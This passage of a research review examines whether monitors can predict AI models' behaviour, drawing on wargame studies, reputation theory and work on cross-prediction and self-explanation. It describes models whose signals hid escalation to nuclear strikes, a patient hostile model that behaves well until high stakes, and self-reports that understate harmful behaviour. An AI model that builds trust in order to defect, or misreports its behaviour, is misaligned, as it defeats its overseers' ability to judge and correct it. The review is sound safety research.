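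Each turn, a model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next action, then chose a public signal and a private action. Both sides moved at the same time. They could see the opponent's signals and actions from the previous five turns, and the worst mismatches between signal and action stayed visible for longer. According to the paper's appendix, a player saw the opponent's signal only after the turn ended. If so, a false signal couldn't mislead the forecast for that turn, but it did become part of the record used for later forecasts.

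The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne numbered from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full conventional assault was 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and a threat to destroy major cities 850. The models saw only the descriptions of the options, not the numbers. The player who chose the higher-numbered action gained territory, and gained more if the gap was large. A lead of five points won the game outright.

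### Forecast errors

The appendix gives these results, in ladder points:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Mean absolute error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The bias is the actual action minus the forecast, so GPT-5.2 tended to forecast too little aggression and Gemini too much. Claude's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. But when Claude forecast too little aggression, it was off by 172 points on average, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2.

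The paper's main text presents the three mean errors as results from the open-ended games, but the appendix labels them as results for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because two forecasts per turn over the tournament's 329 turns would make 658 forecasts, and the table covers about 650. The study therefore doesn't show how much worse the average forecast became under a deadline.

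An error of 85 is also hard to judge. Payne gives no baseline, such as a forecast that the opponent will repeat its last action. The models also faced different opponents. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went above 125, whereas Gemini had to predict a copy of the most erratic player. The ladder's steps are uneven as well. A model that forecast a conventional assault (80) when the opponent announced that it was considering nuclear weapons (125) was off by 45, but one that mistook one kind of nuclear strike for the next could be off by 150.

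### Wrong when it mattered most

Payne writes that the forecasts were often accurate but could be "catastrophically wrong when it mattered most". The main examples come from deadline games in which GPT-5.2 suddenly escalated.

| Scenario and turn | Forecaster | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | 80 | 450 | 370 |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | 250 | 850 | 600 |
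| First strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | 350 | 950 | 600 |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | 100 | 725 | 625 |

The simulation included random accidents that raised some nuclear-level actions by one to three steps. In the last two games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war.

A low average error can include a miss of this size. If 19 forecasts are each off by 58 points and the twentieth is off by 600, the average error is about 85, the same as Claude's.

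The forecasters sometimes noticed the danger. Before the standoff game's decisive turn, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, yet it predicted only a demonstration. Payne sees this as a failure to turn a correct observation into a correct forecast. The format may have contributed, because each model had to name one action and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of a conventional assault (80) and a 20% chance of a threat against cities (850), forecasting 80 gives an expected error of 154 points and forecasting 850 gives 616. The forecast with the lower expected error leaves out the possibility that matters most, which the forecaster could have included by stating its 20% probability.

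### Words and deeds

The widest gap between signal and action that Payne describes in detail came on turn 40, the last turn of an open-ended game that Claude won against GPT-5.2. Claude, playing the declining power, signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175 on the ladder) but chose to target major cities and demand surrender (850). In its private explanation, Claude called its territorial and military position catastrophic and argued that accepting the losses would set off further challenges around the world.

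Claude's signals were more reliable at the bottom of the escalation ladder. When its action was below 200, it was within 50 points of the signal 84% of the time. The action exceeded the signal by more than 50 points 70% of the time when it was between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time when it was above 500. Claude's overall match rate was 72%, so roughly three-quarters of its actions must have been below 200. Opponents rated its signals highly credible about half the time and not credible 8% of the time.

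Some of this pattern arises because Payne grouped the data by the action Claude took. Unusually high actions will tend to exceed their signals even if the mismatches are random. Accidents also contribute, because they happened only at nuclear levels and only raised actions. A monitor would need the figures grouped by something it could know before Claude acts, such as the signal or the state of the game.

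The other two models didn't follow Claude's pattern. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time. When they didn't, it did less than it had announced more often than it did more. Gemini's actions matched its signals 50% of the time, and it did more than it had announced about as often as it did less.

GPT-5.2 signalled its attack in the regime survival game honestly, though the attack looks like a betrayal. It signalled 175 on turn 17 and did 175, then signalled 350 on turn 18 but did only 80. On turn 19 it signalled 725 and chose 725, before the accident. Gemini wrongly forecast 100 because GPT-5.2 had a record of restraint.

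*Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) shorter account of the study, says that the models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them". One of Claude's private explanations supports the claim that they exploit reputations. Claude wrote that the opponent probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. This shows that Claude took advantage of its record on that turn, but not that it had been honest earlier in order to do so.

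### Why a hostile player may act honestly

Economists have studied when it is worth building a reputation on purpose. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one player must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge reliability only by actions. The other player can therefore benefit from being reliable for a while and then exploiting the trust this earns. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) concludes that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend.

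Suppose a client relies on an adviser for five decisions. The first four are worth 1 each and the last is worth 10. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the client loses. The client will stop listening after one false report.

1. An enemy that lies about the first decision gains 1 and then has no further influence.
2. An enemy that tells the truth four times can lie about the last decision and gain 10. Even if each honest report costs it 1, it comes out 6 ahead.
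3. The enemy therefore behaves exactly like a friend for four rounds.
4. Because both types behave alike, four honest reports tell the client nothing about which one it has. If the client started out 95% sure that the adviser was a friend, it is still 95% sure when the large decision arrives.

The enemy waits only if it expects the client to trust its last report. A client with serious doubts would ignore that report, so the enemy would have less reason to wait.

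Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how such doubts change over time. In their example, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. A competitor that stays out gets 0. If it enters, it gets b (between 0 and 1) when the chain gives in and b − 1 when the chain fights. An ordinary chain gets 0 from giving in and −1 from fighting, but more than 1 if the competitor stays out. The chain has a small probability p of being "strong", meaning it prefers to fight.

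An ordinary chain would never fight in the last market, because there are no later competitors to deter. The last competitor therefore faces a fight only if the chain is strong, and enters if p is below b. In the market before that, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that a fight would raise the competitors' estimate of p to b. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then p/b. Entering is profitable if p/b is below b, so the competitor enters if p is below b². The same reasoning gives a threshold of b³ for the third market from the end, and so on.

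With b = 1/2, the thresholds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, counting back from the last market. If p starts at 1/10, competitors stay out until three markets remain. The competitor in the third-from-last market enters and faces a 40% chance that the chain will fight, with 10% coming from a strong chain and 30% from an ordinary chain that is bluffing. If the chain fights, the estimated probability that it is strong rises from 10% to 25%.

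If there are 100 markets and a competitor enters one of the first 96 by mistake, either type of chain will fight. An observer who predicts a fight will be right every time but learn nothing about the chain's type, so its estimate stays at 10% however many of these fights it sees.

The advice example ends in betrayal because the stakes rise, and the chain store gives in because few markets remain. In both, the player weighs what it can gain now against the remaining value of its reputation. A deadline lowers that value, which fits GPT-5.2's late escalations. An action that ends the game, such as a knockout in Payne's simulation, also lowers it. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when players can end the game for good, theory predicts little about whether reputations will form unless it includes strong assumptions about how the game ends.

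The late escalations don't show that GPT-5.2 had been disguising its aims, because a player that dislikes nuclear war but dislikes certain defeat more would also hold back early and attack late. In the minerals game, GPT-5.2 reasoned privately that it had no future turns in which to recover. Its earlier restraint had also hurt its results, since it lost all four open-ended games against the other models.

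### What an accurate record is worth

A long record of good behaviour is still evidence against some kinds of hostile target. Suppose a developer assigns a 90% probability to a harmless target, 5% to a careless hostile one that misbehaves in 5% of tasks, and 5% to a patient hostile one that waits for a large opportunity. After 100 small tasks without misbehaviour, the careless type is almost ruled out, because it had only a 0.6% chance of completing them all without misbehaving. The probability of the patient type rises slightly, to 5.3%.

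Kreps and Wilson find a similar division in their model, where a chain store that cares little enough about the future gives in at the first challenge. Early tests therefore expose impatient players but not patient ones.

A monitor that always predicted good behaviour would have a perfect score after 100 tasks in which a patient target behaved well. If the target behaved well in 999 small tasks and then misbehaved in a large one, the monitor would still be 99.9% accurate. Poker players face a similar problem when an opponent fakes a weakness and later exploits their response, but a patient target need not fake a weakness. Reporting accuracy separately for high-stakes tasks would show how little evidence there is about them, but adding more small tasks would not provide that evidence.

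### How much depends on the set-up

The forecasters in Payne's study were rivals of the models they predicted, not trusted monitors, and each used its forecast to choose its own action. The study covered three models and 21 games, and Payne warns that some of the findings lack firm statistical support.

The role-play may have encouraged the behaviour. The models' briefings described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, and both sides in the first-strike scenario were told that success required decisive nuclear action. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

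Two later experiments with different set-ups found different behaviour. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when one side had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

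*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a game, against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language, even when its side was already certain to win. It had used nuclear weapons in only 17% of Payne's open-ended games. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt but in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised the rate for the English prompt from 40% to 93%, so even a forecaster with a full record of the model's earlier choices in the same scenario could have been badly wrong.

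## Cross-prediction: one language model trained to predict another

The forecasters in Payne's games saw only a few turns of their opponents' play. A developer could give a monitor much more evidence by training it on thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test how much this helps. The study trained one language model to predict another (cross-prediction), then compared its predictions with those of the target model after similar training on its own behaviour. The models used, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, have been replaced by newer ones, but researchers still use the method.

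Binder and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't learn from its behaviour. If it does, an outside monitor lacks that information.

### How the test works

1. The researchers gave the target a short prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and recorded its answer. They set its temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time.
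2. They turned each prompt into a hypothetical question about the answer. For example, if the model received this prompt, what would be the second character of its response? Other questions asked for the first word, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that brought more wealth.
3. They trained the target on about 30,000 of these questions, with the correct answers.
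4. This training slightly changed the target's behaviour, so they recorded its answers again and trained a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the changed target.
5. They tested both models on new kinds of prompts.

The questions are about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. Both models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The training prompts included sentences from Wikipedia and sequences of colours, and the test prompts included sentences from stories and sequences of animals. Training and testing used the same properties, so the test shows whether predictions transfer to new prompts but not to new kinds of questions.

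| Target | Target predicting itself | Other model predicting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. The second row is closer to a trusted monitor's position, because the weaker model is predicting the stronger one. The weaker model was 13 percentage points less accurate there than the stronger model was at predicting itself. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

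Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o scored slightly above the baseline, at 32.6%. If the baseline for predicting the trained GPT-4o is similar, Llama's 36.6% means it learned only a little from 30,000 examples. The highest achievable score was probably far above any of these, since a model's answers at temperature 0 have almost no randomness.

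More data of the same kind didn't help much. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 1,000 to 30,000, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at about 36%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

Llama, the target, was also better calibrated than GPT-4o when predicting its own answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated predictor would give "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a test like this, Llama's predictions about itself differed from its real frequencies by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after it. GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were off by 21.3 points even after training. The training examples contained only Llama's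 most likely answers, so they gave no direct information about how often it chose other answers. Llama had no clear advantage in calibration on questions about ethical choices or multiple-choice answers.

The target's advantage disappeared when Binder and colleagues had both models predict whether Llama, the target, would change its answer if the user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%, so both had learned to predict this behaviour. It is closer to what a developer would want to monitor than the second character of an answer.

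Most models failed to beat the baseline at predicting properties of long answers, even their own. They couldn't reliably predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts properties of its own answers by self-simulation, computing the answer internally and then extracting the property. Given the unfinished phrase "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might compute "Fuji" and its later layers might pick out the second letter, "u".

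This would favour the target because it already contains the mechanism that produces "Fuji". Another model might be more likely to continue with "Everest", and it could not work out the target's answer from facts about mountains. It would have to infer that answer from examples of the target's other answers, which may have little to do with mountains.

Self-simulation would also explain the good calibration, since a model that simulates its answer may have access to the probabilities of the alternatives. Long answers would be hard to predict because a model produces them one word at a time and can't fit all those steps into the computation behind a single short reply. Predicting a response to pushback may be similarly hard, because the model would have to simulate its first answer and then its reaction to the user. Another model, however, may be able to learn which kinds of questions make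 the target give in.

Another experiment tested whether a model was just recalling facts about itself from training. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the new examples contained no questions about what it would do. If the model had only been recalling memorised facts, its predictions would have matched its old behaviour more often than its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

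*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that self-simulation involves privileged access but argues that it is not introspection in a strong sense, because a model can compute an answer and report a property of it without representing anything about its own internal states. The distinction matters less for monitoring, because another model would be at a disadvantage either way.

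### Access or similarity

Another explanation is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most of all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Song and others that found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this effect. If this explanation is right, a developer could gain some of the target's advantage by choosing a monitor from the same model family. But a closely related monitor might share the target's faults, and the developer would still need good evidence that it is harmless.

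*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model with real access to its internal states should do better than another model that sees the same external information. Studies making this comparison have reached different results.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models with no special training for the task to predict things such as the fifth word of their response, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Unlike Binder's, the other models hadn't trained on the target's behaviour, so the advantage may come from privileged access, or only from the other models being less similar to the target or having less evidence about it.

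*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated Binder's comparison with questions about why a model behaved as it did. In one example, a model misdescribed the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. A predictor sees the original conversation and has to judge whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

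The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on about 24,000 of these judgments about themselves, and trained separate copies on the same judgments about the other model. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new cases per target model, the model trained to predict the target did as well as the target trained to predict itself, in both directions. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did about as well or slightly better with no special training, using only the conversation.

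An earlier study had found a self-advantage with the same two small models on a narrower task, in which a hint in the prompt might change the answer to a multiple-choice question. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs. The advantage may be fragile, or models may need more data on a varied task to learn more than the target's general habits. For a developer, their result is more encouraging than Binder's because the questions are more useful and another model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself.

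### Predicting how often a model does something

Developers often need to know how frequently a model will misbehave in a type of situation, not what it will say to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar measured this in the study described earlier. They also changed who the question was about while keeping the information the same.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
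|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking the target about itself had no advantage. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched the target's behaviour better than the target's own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's real behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models.

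Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst, predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did when both had the models' measured rates in other situations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

These results don't arise simply because all the models behave alike. On the tests of whether agents comply with policy, up to 97% of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to the model, and the models mostly failed to predict it. Their answers to the exact questions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models, but self-knowledge did not detectably improve with model size.

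Blandfort and Pawar suggest why their findings differ from Binder's. A model can compute its answer to a single prompt internally and then report it, but that computation doesn't include the rate at which it gives in to users across many law questions, which depends on how it would respond to each one. Both studies found that models predicted themselves poorly without training. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own behavioural records, which improved self-prediction on the kinds of question used in training but transferred little to others.

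### When training changes the target

Training the models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. A trained model could therefore accurately describe how it used to behave instead of how it behaves now. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because every correction to the model's self-description may change the model again.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which a model's explanations keep up with such changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. They derived the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training and added a penalty to discourage large changes in that behaviour.

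Suppose the original model answers A to a question with a hint and B without it. The training example teaches the model to explain that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If training makes the model answer B in both cases, that explanation becomes false. Guo and colleagues tested cases where the correct explanation differed between the old and new behaviour. In these cases, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories, and 63% for refusals of requests.

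To test whether the new behaviour was just easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the model used the same internal computation to answer a question and to explain its answer. They copied internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from one prompt to another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. One would expect this if the model explains its behaviour partly by simulating it.

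Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed much more and its explanations fitted the original behaviour better than the new behaviour, which is the problem Blandfort and Pawar describe. In a separate experiment, explanations tracked current behaviour only when at least about 70% of the training explanations were true of the model at that point in training. The training explanations didn't have to come from the same model. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best after it trained entirely on Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

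The two studies therefore agree that training can make self-descriptions inaccurate by changing the model, but they differ on how often this happens. The penalty and the type of question may each explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues asked about individual prompts, where self-simulation could help, and trained and tested each model on a single kind of task. Their results don't show that a model can track changes in how often it misbehaves across many situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, also describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

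### Getting the information from the target

If the target has information that a monitor lacks, the developer can try to obtain it without asking the target. As Binder and colleagues point out, the simplest way to find out what a model would do with a prompt is to run it on that prompt. This is harder for long tasks or dangerous situations, and the target might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

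A predictor can also examine the target's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate activations into descriptions or lists of concepts. None improved its predictions of whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools often identified both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

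The developer can also ask the target to explain itself, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such explanations help outside predictors more than explanations written by other models. But a monitor that relies on them depends on the target's honesty. In the training experiments, the researchers rewarded correct answers and could check every answer by running the model. A target with a hidden goal could answer truthfully whenever the developer could check and lie about the rare situation that matters, as the enemy adviser in Sobel's model tells the truth until the stakes are high. Guo and colleagues say it is unknown whether explanations would remain accurate if a model learned to deceive.

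Self-reports can be biased even when nobody has given the model a hidden goal. On six tests of harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On one test of tool misuse under pressure, the models almost always denied that they would misuse tools. If a target behaves worse than it predicted, a developer can't conclude from this alone that it lied. Blandfort and Pawar tried changing the models' incentives to answer accurately but couldn't fully separate deliberate misreporting from ignorance.

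## Explanations: small models predicting frontier models' answers

A model's explanation of one answer may help a monitor predict the next. If the explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, an observer might expect a different answer about a much younger patient. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question.

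*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the most capable models at the start of 2026. The five predictors were mostly smaller models, so they were in a similar position to a trusted monitor. But they weren't trained on the target's behaviour and saw only one of its earlier answers.

### How the test works

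1. The target answers a question with two possible answers and explains its choice.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same dataset.
3. A predictor reads the first question, the target's answer and the second question, then predicts the target's second answer. It also makes a prediction with the explanation included.
4. The target answers the second question, and the researchers score both predictions.

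The questions came from seven datasets. Three were medical and covered whether a patient had heart disease, had diabetes or would have a recurrence of breast cancer. Three others covered whether an employee would leave soon, whether someone in the 1994 US census data earned over $50,000 a year, and whether a bank customer opened a term deposit. In the seventh, Moral Machines, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the question is which group of people should die. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 pairs in total.

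In the first six datasets, each pair describes two existing records that differ in at most two features. Earlier studies often edited one feature at a time, which can create impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

### How much the explanations helped

When the target was GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy was 72.5% without its explanations and 82.05% with them. They could have gained at most 27.5 percentage points and actually gained 9.55. Normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

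(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.347, or 34.7%.

A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse. The table shows results for seven of the targets, averaged over the predictors.

| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
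| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The predictors were about as accurate on GPT-5.2 as on the smaller GPT-5 mini, so a more capable target wasn't necessarily harder to predict. But these questions had only two answers, which gave a capable model little opportunity to respond in a way that a weaker one wouldn't come up with.

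Randomness in the targets' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. The researchers ran Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B repeatedly to find each model's most likely answer to every second question. A predictor that always guessed that answer would have a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma, equivalent to accuracies of about 94% and 97%. The actual prediction accuracy was about 81% for both, so most of the errors had other causes.

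Explanations also helped less when the second question was less like the first. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, the normalized gain fell steadily as the maximum number of features that could differ between the two records rose from one to three to five. Explanations of routine work might therefore give a monitor little help in predicting what the target will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Stronger and weaker predictors

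A false change is a prediction that the target will switch its answer when it actually keeps it. The last two columns show how often each predictor made this mistake in pairs where the target's answer stayed the same.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
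| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The weaker predictors gained the most from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash had less room to improve than Qwen3-32B, but it also achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement (23% versus 34%). Even without explanations, Gemini was more accurate than Qwen was with them. A developer might therefore gain more from a stronger predictor than from the target's explanations, if the stronger predictor is also trustworthy. The comparison is approximate because the results for the two strongest predictors come from about 20,000 predictions each, and the others from about 122,000.

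Weaker predictors may predict too many changes because they treat a different question as needing a different answer. Correcting this bias could account for Qwen3-32B's entire improvement. If the targets repeated their answers in 65% of pairs, the drop in wrongly predicted changes would add about 12 points to its accuracy (0.65 × 18.4), and its actual gain was 11.9. In that case, the explanations wouldn't have made Qwen any better at predicting when the target did change its answer, which may matter most for monitoring.

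### When every predictor is wrong

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The term is a little too strong, because the count can include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, and cases where the target's second answer randomly differed from its usual one.

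Some explanations did support the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, this principle still favoured continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died both times, so a predictor that ignored the explanation and guessed that gender mattered would have been right.

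Explanations helped least with these moral dilemmas. The average normalized gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. The gain was negative for all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, and fell to −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. In a separate test on social stereotypes, the gains were only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Choices like these are probably more relevant than diagnoses to monitoring for hidden motives. But the datasets differ in many ways, so the low gains may not be due to the moral content.

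The study found little sign that the models were hiding prejudice in the income questions. Their explanations were more often misleading when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when the person's race, sex or age differed. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

A target's stated confidence may help a monitor decide how much weight to give an explanation. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when its stated confidence was high, 8.9 points when it was medium, and 2.9 points when it was low. Explanations from the other proprietary models also helped more at high confidence than at medium.

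### The target's explanation or another model's

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it has little to do with how the target reached its answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Target family | Normalized gain from its own explanation | Normalized gain from another model's explanation |
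|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The target's own explanation helped more in every family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of pay, seniority, age and education. Five predictors then forecast GPT-5.2's answer for a second employee, who had been there longer and was better educated. All five were right after reading GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong after reading Claude's.

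The average advantage was small, though, at only about one percentage point of accuracy even for GPT-5, where it was largest. Another model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so a developer who distrusts the target could have a trusted model explain the target's answer instead. However, the trusted model would probably give the usual reasons for such an answer and miss a hidden motive. The substitute explanations also came from some of the best models in their families, and a weaker model might do less well.

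### Why other tests give different results

The size of the gain from explanations can depend on how researchers score a refusal to guess. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points with GPT-3.5 as the predictor and 15 with GPT-4.1, but the study counted a refusal to guess as an error.

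In one version of the test, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers from 47.6% to 80.7%. Most of this gain came from guessing more often, in 91.4% of cases instead of 56.6%. When GPT-3.5 did guess, it was right 88.2% of the time with explanations and 84.3% without them.

Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Reading a target's explanations could therefore make human reviewers much more confident in their predictions without making them much more accurate.

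How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) paired questions about the same Wikipedia passage and had GPT-5 mini predict the answers of three older, smaller models. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by about 3 to 4.5 points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

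Some of the benefit from the reasoning came from overlap between the questions. In one example, the target's reasoning included a statement that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when that office was founded, so the predictor could infer that the target would find no answer. Reasoning from another model also helped, though less than the target's own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, the Qwen models' final explanations helped more than their raw reasoning, which was about five times as long.

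A predictor can also do well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how other programs would classify short texts, such as biographies sorted by profession. The programs had misclassified half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only a task description and the category names, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, so they made many of the same mistakes as the programs.

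Adding explanations changed few of these predictions. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against someone being a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. A monitor that relies on its own answers can predict a target that gives similar answers, but it is likely to fail when the target behaves unusually.

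In a study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues directly tested whether explanations help predict unusual behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B explained their own mistakes and other unexpected responses, but the explanations didn't help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers suggest that their result may differ from that of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because that paper used short, structured records instead of open-ended prompts.

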